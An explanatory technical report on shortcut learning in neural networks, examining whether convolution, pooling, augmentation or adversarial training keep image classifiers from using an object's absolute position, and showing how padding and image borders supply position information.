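# Shortcut learning and absolute position: do pooling, data augmentation or adversarial training stop neural networks from using an object's location?

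## What is shortcut learning, and when is an object's position a shortcut?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system solves its task with a cue that its designers did not intend it to use. The cue is correlated with the right answer in the training data, so relying on it works there and on any new data where the correlation holds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

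An object's position in the image can be a cue of this kind. It is about as simple as a cue can be, but for years many researchers believed that the usual type of image network could not use it.

To give a simple example of a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues made 2,000 images of a star and 2,000 of a moon, each 200 by 200 pixels. Every star was in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A shape's height and left-right position together therefore determined its class, though neither did alone. They then trained a small neural network with three layers to tell the shapes apart. A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before, and training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels. The network classified every training image correctly and easily classified new images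 laid out in the same way. When the experimenters scattered the shapes over the whole image, accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

### Which rules fit the data

Any classifier implements a decision rule that maps images to labels. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules by which images they classify correctly. Most possible rules are non-solutions, which fail even on the training images. For example, a rule that labels an image "star" whenever it contains a white pixel can't separate stars from moons, since moons have white pixels too. Other rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, because they rely on overfitting features, which are quirks of the particular training examples. To catch overfitting, researchers hold back part of the data as a test set. If the training and test images come from the same distribution, this is called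 an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test.

Shortcuts and the intended solution are both rules that pass the i.i.d. test. An o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, and only the intended solution passes it.

At least three rules pass the i.i.d. test in the toy problem: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), and by location. Nothing in the 4,000 labelled images marks shape as the intended rule, though people assume it is. Three of the researchers explain in *Shortcuts*, an essay for a wider audience in The Gradient, that location and shape are equally valid solutions under the training setup, so there is no reason to expect a network to settle on shape.

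*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes a precise one that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part gives information about the label that the core part does not, but only during training. By that definition, location would not count as spurious in the stars and moons example, because shape already fully determines the label. Location does meet a looser condition from *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers. Under that condition, an attribute A is suspect if P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Half of all training images show a star, but every image with its object in the top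 right quarter does. The same work separates the suspect attributes in a dataset from the subset on which a trained model relies, since a network may not use every shortcut available in the dataset.

This report defines a shortcut by its behaviour, as a decision rule that works on test data like the training data but fails when an unintended cue no longer goes with the label. In a location shortcut, that cue is the object's absolute position, meaning its place relative to the image frame. This excludes position relative to other objects, which can help define the scene, as when a hat sits above a face.

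A network is sometimes right to use absolute position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, point out that people photograph sofas at the bottom of the picture and sky at the top, and that a network should use location where it truly separates the classes. Position becomes a shortcut when its link to the label is an accident of the dataset and will not hold where the network is used.

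### Why convolution seemed to rule the shortcut out

The network that failed on scattered stars was fully connected, meaning each unit in its first layer had a separate weight for every pixel. With 40,000 pixels and 1,024 units, the first layer alone needs about 41 million weights. Having separate weights for each pixel also makes location very easy to use. A unit with positive weights in the top right quarter and zeros elsewhere responds to anything white in that quarter, whether it is a star or a moon.

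A convolutional layer works with a small grid of weights, the filter or kernel, and slides it across the image. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The results form a feature map, a new image with high values wherever the old one resembles the filter's pattern. A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, its channels. In one dimension, with a filter f of 2k + 1 weights and an image x, the output at place t is

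y[t] = Σ f[j] · x[t − j], summed over j from −k to k.

Because the weights f[j] are the same for every t, moving the object five pixels to the right moves its response in the feature map five pixels to the right. This property, called translation equivariance, means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Translation invariance, by contrast, means that the output doesn't change when the input shifts. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, list confusion between the two as one reason convolutional networks got a reputation for invariance. An equivariant layer preserves information about the object's position, so invariance requires something else to discard it.

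Pooling summarises a region of a feature map by its average or maximum. Local pooling does this in small windows and leaves a smaller map, in which every value still has a position. If the image moves slightly, the maximum in a window often stays the same, though Kainz's lecture slides, *Deep Learning*, call this invariance only approximate. Global pooling takes the average or maximum over the entire map and leaves one number per channel.

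Put together, these pieces give the standard argument for immunity:

1. Convolution is equivariant, so moving an object moves its responses in the feature maps and does nothing else to them.
2. Global pooling returns the same number wherever in the map the responses lie.
3. The layers after the pooling receive only these numbers.

The output therefore cannot depend on the object's position. In symbols, pool(conv(shift(x))) = pool(shift(conv(x))) = pool(conv(x)). This also holds with more convolutional layers, because each layer's output shifts with its input.

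Kayhan and van Gemert describe this argument in order to dispute it, but the view behind it is common. Biscione and Bowers quote several statements of it, including one from 2018 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote that convolution lets a network presume, even without direct experience, that a circle in the top left is the same thing as a circle in the bottom right.

Geirhos and colleagues made the same claim in a footnote to their toy example, writing that a convolutional network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design". Their appendix gives some evidence from a second network, which has three convolutional layers of 128 channels each, global average pooling, and a final layer that turns the 128 averages into a decision. Trained on the same diagonal arrangement, it scored 100% on both the training images and the scattered ones.

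That result shows that one convolutional network did not take the shortcut. "By design" is a much stronger claim, that no such network could. The version that Geirhos and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2020 no longer has the footnote in the main text. It keeps a sentence from the preprint saying that convolutions "make it harder for a model to use location". That is different from saying that the use of location is "prevented", which is the only one of the two claims that follows from the standard argument.

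The argument is valid, so if its conclusion is false for real networks, one of the premises must fail in practice. The first is the main one to check. The formula for y[t] gives exact equivariance on an image without borders, but real images have borders, and Kayhan and van Gemert identify these as the source of location information. Biscione and Bowers add that networks usually keep only some of the values in a feature map, which also breaks exact equivariance. The third premise describes only some networks, because older designs such as AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, put fully connected layers on top of the convolutional ones.

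The other way to fight a shortcut is to change the training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or cropped ones, and keeps their labels. Adversarial training searches a stated set of allowed changes for the one that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed image. The allowed changes might be shifts of the whole image or faint changes to single pixels that leave every object where it was, so you can't tell from the name whether the method changes objects' positions.

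### Carrying position, reacting to it, relying on it

"The network uses position" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

Position decodability is how well an object's position can be read from the network's internal features. Researchers usually measure it with a linear probe. They freeze the network, record its features h for many images, and fit a simple model ŷ = g(Wh + b) to predict the position. If the probe predicts well, the features contain position information. Shift sensitivity is how much the network's output changes when the same image is shifted. Position reliance is the use of position as evidence for the class. A network that relies on position fails when position and class are no longer correlated.

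A made-up network shows how these come apart. Suppose that its last layer before the decision holds two numbers. The number s is +1 for a star and −1 for a moon. The number q is +1 if the object lies in one of the two quarters where training put the stars, and −1 if it lies in one of the other two. The network answers "star" when its final score is above zero. Here are three ways to compute that score:

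| Final score | Can a probe read the quarter? | Does the score change if the object moves to a neighbouring quarter? | Accuracy, training arrangement | Accuracy, arrangement swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | yes | no | 100% | 100% |
| s × (2 + q) | yes | yes | 100% | 100% |
| s + 2q | yes | yes | 100% | 0% |

With the score s, the features contain position, but it doesn't affect the decision. With s × (2 + q), a star scores 3 in one place and 1 in another, so position changes the network's confidence, but the sign is always right. Position counts as evidence for a class only with s + 2q, where a star in a moon quarter scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the network outputs "moon".

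Research on language models, where probes are a standard tool, already distinguishes between information a network carries and information it uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that features can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked a language model's features in two ways, by how strongly a probe drew on them and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Removing features that scored high on both rankings flipped the answer substantially more than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. None of this work is about images, but the same reasoning applies to vision networks. A probe that finds position in one shows only that position can be decoded from it. To test whether a network uses information, *Mechanistic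 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing that information and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Shift sensitivity is also a poor measure of reliance on position, and it errs in both directions. The second score in the table changes with position but doesn't rely on it. The third relies entirely on position, but it stays at 3 when a star moves a few pixels within its own quarter, so the network would look completely stable in a test with small shifts.

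### Why an i.i.d. test cannot find a location shortcut

All three scores in the table reach 100% on the training arrangement. This happens whenever every star lies in a star quarter and every moon in a moon quarter, because a rule based on shape and a rule based on location then give the same answer on every image in an i.i.d. test. A larger test set from the same source cannot distinguish the rules, because they agree on the added images too.

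Swapping the positions separates the two rules, because they then give different answers on every image. With stars in the moon quarters and moons in the star quarters, a network that uses only shape scores 100% and one that uses only location scores 0%. A network that guesses, perhaps because the images are unfamiliar, scores about 50%. Kayhan and van Gemert built a test like this with coloured blocks. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. It took instructions and irrelevant visual cues that had always appeared together in training, switched which cue went with which instruction, and counted how often the robot attempted the task suggested by the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

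Scattering the objects at random, as Geirhos and colleagues did, is a less informative test, because a pure location rule and guessing both score about 50%. Roughly half of the scattered images will match the training arrangement by chance, and the network presumably gets nearly all of those right, since it handled new images of that kind easily. Its overall accuracy of 51.0% would then mean about 2% on the other half, with almost every star labelled a moon when it appeared in a quarter of the image where moons had been in training. Geirhos and colleagues do not publish this split, so the 2% is an inference, but a network that was merely confused would not be wrong so consistently.

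## Why would a network learn position rather than shape?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training images. In the stars and moons problem, a network can bring the loss close to zero using either location or shape, so the loss alone can't explain why the fully connected network learned to use location.

Which cue a network relies on depends partly on which it learns first. A common loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and s is the network's score. During training, each image's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(ys)), which is 0.5 when the score is zero and less than 0.01 once ys reaches 5. If one cue quickly produces large correct scores on every training image, almost nothing is left to drive the learning of another.

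*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) offers a similar explanation for an experiment in which a network preferred a low-level cue to a high-level one. The high-level cue took by far the most passes through the data to learn when it was the only cue available.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Location and shape both have a predictivity of 100% in the stars and moons training set, so a preference for one must come from something else, and availability is the obvious candidate.

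Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties separately by generating artificial data from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The core feature was the more predictive one in most of their experiments. For an example of class y, each number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, so its sign usually matches the label. The probability of a match, ρ = P(sign(z) = y), is the feature's predictivity. It is 90% when μ is 1.28 and 85% when μ is 1.04.

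The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length one and the α's are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input but doesn't make it right any more often. The experimenters could also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing it through random nonlinear layers that the network then has to undo.

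After training, they tested each network on a 30 by 30 grid of combinations of z_s and z_c, including many where the two point to different classes. They measured reliance on the shortcut as how closely the network's answers follow the sign of z_s minus how closely those answers follow the sign of z_c, which gives a score from −1 to 1. Some reliance is correct because the shortcut carries information about the label, so they define the shortcut bias as the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

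When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, and one example network had a bias of 0.53 toward the shortcut. When the shortcut was 85% predictive, the core feature was 90% predictive, and the amplification ratio was 64, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut. Nesting the core feature also increased this bias.

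Linear networks were relatively unbiased. Adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation, such as the ReLU (which replaces negative values by zero), was enough to produce a clear bias. Hermann and colleagues explain this with the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks. Training such a network is approximately the same as predicting each new input from the labels of the training examples, weighted by how similar they are to it. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity, called the kernel. They then calculated how strongly the prediction responds when each feature is rescaled slightly. In a linear network the two responses are always equal. In a ReLU network, the difference between them has the same sign as

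(α_s μ_s)² − (α_c μ_c)².

The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. For features of 85% and 90% predictivity, the values of μ above imply that the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is amplified about 1.24 times as much as the more predictive one. The proof assumes two layers and little spread within each class, and it uses a quadratic approximation to the ReLU kernel. The two responses first differ in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

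The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. They placed the shapes at random, so position was not a cue. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network over-relied on the circle's colour even when the square's colour was more predictive. Networks trained on photographs of birds against land or water classified birds on the "wrong" background more accurately when the training images had larger birds, backgrounds with missing patches, or greyscale backgrounds.

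### Simplicity bias

Besides being amplified, a cue can be easy to learn because it requires only a simple rule. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the complexity of this rule by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands, or "slabs".

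One dataset had 50 coordinates, each of which could perfectly predict the label by itself. One coordinate was linear, meaning that a single threshold separated the classes, while in the other 49 the classes alternated across five slabs. After training, the experimenters shuffled selected coordinates between examples to break their link with the label. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the networks' ability to separate the classes to chance, whereas shuffling all 49 others had no effect. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the linear coordinate.

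Shah and colleagues then built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The digit and the vehicle both indicated the class. Four convolutional networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

Networks kept this preference even when it made them less accurate. In another dataset, the linear coordinate predicted the label 95% of the time and every seven-slab coordinate predicted it every time. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on test data, and fell to 50% when the experimenters shuffled the linear coordinate. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, where the weights on the complex coordinate barely move from their starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later established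 the bias for such networks under a more rigorous definition of a feature.

But a network can prefer one cue and still use others. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks to sort simple shapes into three classes, with colour, size, shape and orientation all indicating the correct class. They then tested the networks on every combination of these cues and counted how often the answer matched each one. A fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost every time, so their answers matched the other cues only at the chance rate of 33.3%. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also preferred colour, but its answers followed size, shape and orientation to some extent too.

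Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to the number of weight settings that implement each rule. They argue that a cue with a short description has far more of these settings, so training is more likely to find one. In the 2019 experiment, the network began to use the high-level cue as well when the experimenters added false patterns to the less abstract one. Shah and colleagues got a different result with the 95% coordinate, so how far a network ignores the harder cue seems to depend on the task and the architecture.

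### Where in the network the shortcut arises

If a network learned a shortcut in one layer, you might be able to repair only that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* with three datasets and four architectures. In one dataset, they blended a small handwritten digit into the top left corner of each photograph, and the digit usually indicated the photograph's class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images misclassified 25.3% of clean test images, where the digit was uninformative, compared with 4.3% for the same network trained on clean data.

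To find out which layers caused the extra errors, they divided each network into six blocks and trained hybrids, with some blocks learning from clean images and others from the same images with the shortcut. They trained each hybrid alongside an ordinary network that shared some of its blocks, so every block could adapt gradually to its neighbours, as in normal training, and only the data differed.

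The comparison separates two effects. Spurious feature encoding is the extra error from training the earlier blocks on shortcut data instead of clean data, when the later blocks learn from shortcut data in both cases. Core feature forgetting is the extra error that remains when the earlier blocks learn from shortcut data but the later blocks learn from clean data. It measures how much useful information the earlier blocks no longer supply.

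No single block explained all of the encoding or all of the forgetting. For the corner digit, the block that contributed most to encoding accounted for between 49% and 76% of it, depending on the architecture, and no block accounted for more than 10% of the forgetting. The contributions generally didn't add up to 100%, which indicates that the blocks interact. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcut learning spreads through the whole network, with encoding mainly in the earlier blocks and forgetting in the later ones.

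The forgetting is spread unevenly, however. When they added blocks one at a time from the input onwards, 67% to 88% of it appeared at the last step, the final linear layer. These figures are for pretrained networks trained further on data where the shortcut was nearly always present. Training only the final layer on clean data removed most of the extra error, so most of the information about the real object was still in the features, but the final layer wasn't using it.

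The digit was always in the same corner, whatever the class, so this was not a location shortcut. Its identity gave the class away.

### How available is position?

A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel, which makes location easy to use. Suppose white pixels count as 1 and black ones as 0, and a star covers 1,200 pixels and a moon 1,000. If every pixel in the star quarters has a weight of +1 and every pixel in the moon quarters has a weight of −1, a star in the training arrangement scores 1,200 and a moon −1,000, a gap of 2,200. A rule based on size could give every pixel a weight of +1 and subtract 1,100, but a star would then score 100 and a moon −100, a gap of 200. With weights of the same magnitude, location separates the classes eleven times as widely as size does.

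Shape is harder to learn than position. No single set of pixel weights can distinguish a star from a moon of equal area wherever they appear. Over all positions (ignoring the image edges), both shapes cover each pixel equally often, so their average scores are the same. A shape rule that works everywhere needs hidden units, and a fully connected network has to learn it separately for each place. This would explain why the network uses position, but it is an inference from the architecture, because Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue the network used and not how available each cue was.

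A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each into a list of numbers and adds a positional encoding that marks where the patch lies. Each patch's position is therefore explicit from the first layer, though the network still has to identify which patches contain the object. This should make the object's location easier to extract than in a convolutional network, but that is again an inference. Scimeca and colleagues varied position at random in their main comparison, and no one appears to have published a measurement of position competing with other cues in a transformer.

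A convolutional network reuses each filter across the whole image, which makes shape much easier to learn. Away from the border, a filter's input doesn't reveal where in the image it is. Position should therefore be one of the less available cues and take several layers to work out. *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) gives some support for this. In a network trained on images of digits with several misleading cues, classifiers identified texture best from the first block's features and position best from the last block's. This result shows how well position can be decoded from the features, but not whether the network relies on it.

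Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, did let position compete with other cues. They placed a handwritten digit in one cell of a three by three grid and gave each digit a usual cell, a usual colour, a usual background and so on. Each of seven such cues took its usual value in 70% of the training images. In the test set the cues were unrelated to the digit. If a network relies on a cue, it should do better on test images where the cue happens to have its usual value. A small convolutional network gave these results:

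| Cue | Accuracy, usual value | Accuracy, other values | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit colour | 74.6% | 38.7% | 35.9 |
| Background colour | 70.3% | 39.1% | 31.2 |
| Texture | 69.4% | 39.1% | 30.3 |
| Shape of distracting objects | 69.2% | 39.2% | 30.0 |
| Colour of distracting objects | 68.9% | 39.4% | 29.5 |
| Texture colour | 65.2% | 39.7% | 25.5 |
| Digit position | 48.3% | 41.6% | 6.7 |

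Position was by far the weakest cue. A small part of the difference may come from the design, since ten digits had to share nine cells. Shrestha and colleagues suggested that convolutional networks can't use position. To test this, they added CoordConv layers, which supply each pixel's coordinates as extra input. Across the standard network and seven bias-reduction methods, the gap for position was 2.2 to 8.7 points without these layers and 11.1 to 25.6 points with them.

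The link between position and digit was the same in both cases, so the increase came from how available position was to the network. The original network could apparently make some use of position even without being given coordinates, because its gap, though small at 6.7 points, was positive for every method in the paper's detailed results.

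## How does a convolutional network find out where an object is?

A convolutional network that receives no coordinates can still get an object's position from the edge of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert showed that the network can do this even when the object is far from any edge.

### Which pixels the filter misses

A one-dimensional convolution computes y[t] = Σ f[j] · x[t − j], with j running from −k to k. If the image's pixels are numbered 1 to n, the sum at t = 1 includes x[0], which doesn't exist. The network's designer therefore has to choose the positions t where the network computes an output, and the values to assume beyond the edge. These assumed values are called padding, and are usually zero.

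There are three common types of convolution. Valid convolution computes an output only where the whole filter fits inside the image, so it needs no padding, but the feature map shrinks at every layer. Same convolution centres the filter on each pixel, which keeps the map the same size. Most modern image networks use same convolution, because the maps in a deep network would otherwise shrink to almost nothing. Full convolution computes an output wherever the filter overlaps the image by at least one pixel, so the map grows.

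To see how these types treat different pixels, count the filter positions that touch pixel a. The pixel contributes to output t if t − a lies between −k and k, so the count C(a) is the number of output places within k of a. For a pixel in the interior, this is 2k + 1. Near an edge, some of those places may have no output. Working this out for each type gives the following, with the last column showing the counts for an image of five pixels and a filter of three weights (n = 5, k = 1):

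| Type | Output places | Padding per side | C(a) | Counts for pixels 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | k + 1 to n − k | 0 | min(a, 2k + 1, n − a + 1) | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| Same | 1 to n | k | min(a + k, 2k + 1, n − a + k + 1) | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Full | 1 − k to n + k | 2k | 2k + 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

(The formula for valid convolution assumes that the image has at least 4k + 1 pixels.)

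With "same" convolution, for example, pixel 1 contributes only to outputs 1 and 2, because there is no output 0. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a 3 by 3 filter covers a corner pixel once under "valid" convolution, four times under "same" and nine times under "full". *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) also points this out.

The effect spreads inwards with depth. After two layers of "same" convolution, the five pixels have 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 paths to the outputs. Pixel 2 now has fewer paths than pixel 3, although they had the same number after the first layer.

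The counts are the same at both ends, but the filter's weights can distinguish left from right. Pixel a contributes to output a + j through the weight f[j]. At the left end, pixel 1 would have contributed to the missing output 0 through f[−1]. At the right end, pixel n would have contributed to the missing output n + 1 through f[1]. A filter whose only nonzero weight is f[1] therefore responds to a bright pixel at the left end but not to one at the right end.

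### How a filter can turn position into a yes or no

If that filter has f[1] = 1, then y[t] = x[t − 1], so the layer shifts its input one place to the right. With same convolution and zero padding, the shift puts a zero at the left end and drops the last pixel.

Now stack L of these layers and give them an image that is black except for one bright pixel of value 1 at place p. Each layer moves the pixel one place to the right, so it ends up at p + L, provided that this is at most n. If p + L is greater than n, the pixel has left the map and only zeros remain. Global max pooling over the last map therefore gives

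1 if p ≤ n − L, and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose one image 100 pixels wide has a bright pixel at place 40, and another image of the same width has one at place 60. After 50 layers, the first pixel is at place 90, and the second would be at place 110, which is outside the image. The pooled value is therefore 1 for the first image and 0 for the second, although neither pixel started near the edge. Any number of layers from 41 to 60 would separate these two images, and some depth will separate any two different places.

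A real network can do this with far fewer layers. A filter with five weights can shift its input by two places at once. If downsampling has left neighbouring values in the map 16 image pixels apart, each one-place shift covers 16 pixels. The network can also detect a shape first and then shift the response, so that the pooled value means something like "there is a star in the left half".

When an object is near the edge, moving it can push some of its responses out of the feature maps, so pooling has fewer responses to summarise. The standard argument for immunity fails here because its first premise is that moving an object only moves its responses.

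Full convolution prevents this because after L layers the map extends to place n + L, so the pixel at p + L is always inside it and the maximum is always 1. Circular padding, which fills in missing values from the opposite side of the image, also keeps the pixel, since it returns on the left after leaving on the right. Valid convolution, which uses no padding, loses the pixel from more starting places. Each layer removes one place from each end of the map while the pixel moves right, so the pixel remains only if p ≤ n − 2L.

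Ordinary training produces filters that exploit the edge of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert put the same image patch in the top left or the bottom right of an image and trained a network to classify its location. The network had a single convolutional layer with one 5 by 5 filter, followed by a ReLU and global max pooling. It classified the location perfectly, whereas an exactly translation-invariant network would have done no better than chance.

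### How far from the edge does this work?

The edge can affect a unit only if it is reached by the unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect the unit. In a stack of L layers with three-weight filters and no downsampling, the receptive field is 2L + 1 pixels wide, and downsampling makes it grow much faster. In modern networks it is often larger than the whole image.

Kayhan and van Gemert measured how far from the edge of an image a network can still classify location. They took 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, shrank them to 56 by 56 pixels, and divided them equally between training, validation and testing. They placed each photograph on a black square of 112 by 112 pixels, once in the top left corner and once in the bottom right. The network had to classify which corner the photograph was in. They then added a black border of 0,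 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels on all four sides to move the photograph further from the edge.

The experiments compared three networks. BagNet-33 is a version of ResNet whose receptive field is limited to 33 by 33 pixels, while ResNet-18 and the deeper DenseNet-121 have much larger receptive fields. Each network either was trained on the task from scratch or had its convolutional weights frozen, at random values or at values learned from ImageNet.

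All three networks could classify location when the photographs were close to the edge. BagNet-33 failed when they were far from the edge, as expected from its small receptive field. Networks with random weights succeeded only relatively close to the edge, those with ImageNet weights further away, and those trained from scratch furthest away. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a border of 128 pixels. In a standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, no pixel is more than 112 from an edge, so this range covers the whole image.

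The networks trained from scratch were trained only on location, so their results show what a network can learn about position, not what it normally learns. The frozen ImageNet weights are more informative because they were trained to recognise objects, and position was still easier to read from them at a distance than from random weights. This shows only that position can be decoded, not that a network relies on it, which Kayhan and van Gemert tested separately with the coloured blocks.

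### Reading position from a frozen network

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) independently found the same effect by a different method. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, they tested whether the position of every point in an image can be read from a network trained only to classify objects.

Researchers froze two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and took feature maps from five depths in each. They resized the maps to 28 by 28, stacked them, and trained a read-out layer, a single 3 by 3 convolution, to produce a "position map" from them. In one target map, for instance, the values increased steadily from left to right. Each target was the same for every image, so the read-out layer could not produce it by recognising objects. The read-out layer also had no padding, so it could get information about the image's edges only from the frozen features.

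They scored the result with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the output ranks all the points in the right order and around 0 if the order is random. The scores for the left-to-right map were:

| Input to the read-out layer | Photographs | All-black image | All-white image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The image itself | 0.012 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG16 features | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-152 features | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.994 |

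The blank images are the most convincing evidence. They look the same everywhere, so the difference between left and right must come from the network itself.

Deeper layers of VGG16 contained more position information, with the score rising from 0.101 at the first of the five depths to 0.657 at the last. Extra channels don't fully explain the increase, because the last two depths had the same number of channels but scored 0.610 and 0.657. The increase fits the path counts above, where the influence of the edge spreads inwards layer by layer. A wider read-out filter also raised the score, from 0.542 at 1 by 1 to 0.828 at 7 by 7.

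To find where the position information comes from, Islam and colleagues removed all the padding from VGG16, and the score fell from 0.742 to 0.381. They also trained VGG16 on other tasks with and without padding. In semantic segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without. They took both results as evidence that networks get position information from padding and need that information for such tasks.

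In *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020) pointed out that this comparison is flawed because removing the padding also shrinks the feature maps. The last pooled map in VGG16 goes from 7 by 7 values to a single value, and a network with one value for the whole image will do badly at segmentation whether or not it needs position. The same problem affects the read-out score, because stretching one value over a 28 by 28 map gives the same number everywhere.

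### Comparing types of padding

A fairer test changes the values in the padding but not the size of the maps. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) did this in *Position, Padding and Predictions*. They trained a five-layer version of VGG on object classification with several types of padding, then read position from its last layer as before. Reflection padding mirrors the pixels near the edge, and replication padding repeats the outermost ones.

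| Padding | Left-to-right map | Map with a central peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Circular | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Replication | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Reflection | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

Zero padding gave clearly more readable position than the other three types, even though all four keep the maps the same size. This supports the original claim about zero padding without the problem that Murase and colleagues found. (A variant called partial convolution scored slightly higher still, at 0.424 and 0.604, but it also pads with zeros.)

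Circular padding came second, which is surprising because it keeps every response in the map. Islam and colleagues suggest that this is because the left and right sides of a photograph rarely match, so joining them creates a sudden change in value at the border.

Besides removing responses, padding can reveal position by creating a visible seam that filters detect. With zero padding, the seam is a step from ordinary values down to zero. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), a study of image generators, explains this in terms of probability. An image with continuous values almost never contains an exact zero, so a patch with zeros from the padding could only have come from certain places in the image. The signal is less clear in deeper layers, where the ReLU also produces many exact zeros.

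Separating the two effects also resolves an apparent contradiction about full convolution. Kayhan and van Gemert recommend it for removing location information. But when Islam and colleagues applied their read-out layer directly to photographs, its score rose from 0.012 with no padding to 0.274 with one row of zeros on each side and 0.397 with two, which is the padding full convolution uses for a 3 by 3 filter.

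The background can explain both results. Kayhan and van Gemert's artificial images had a black background, so zero padding looked the same as the background and a filter in the first layer had no line to detect. The network could get position only from lost filter responses, and full convolution loses none. A photograph is not black at the edge, so the zeros form a line, and more padding makes it wider.

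Full convolution therefore removes position exactly only under special conditions, such as a black background and layers that add no constant to their outputs. Otherwise, the filters also respond to the border between the image and the padding. This needn't affect the classification of an object far from the border, because global average pooling adds the same border response to the object's response wherever the object is. But when the object and the border lie within the same receptive field, their responses can combine in ways that depend on the distance between them. Full convolution also requires more computation, and Kayhan and van Gemert found that it made ResNet-50 about 15% slower to train.

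### Does the effect stop near the border?

The 2021 study also measured how padding affects accuracy at different distances from the border. Islam and colleagues placed a 32 by 32 pixel photograph in one cell of a larger grid and trained ResNet-18 to name the object in it. The grids ranged from 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 cells, and the empty cells were black, white or the average colour of the photographs. They trained the network with the photograph equally likely to be in any cell, then tested it on each cell separately.

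With zero padding, accuracy hardly depended on the size of the grid or its colour. On the white grid, it was 82.4% with 3 by 3 cells and 79.7% with 13 by 13. Without padding, the same increase in grid size lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 24.9% on the white grid, but only from 82.7% to 78.8% on the black one. Black cells consist of zeros, so those around the photograph served as padding. Removing the padding reduced accuracy most in the outermost cells and less towards the centre, but on the white grid it reduced accuracy even in the centre.

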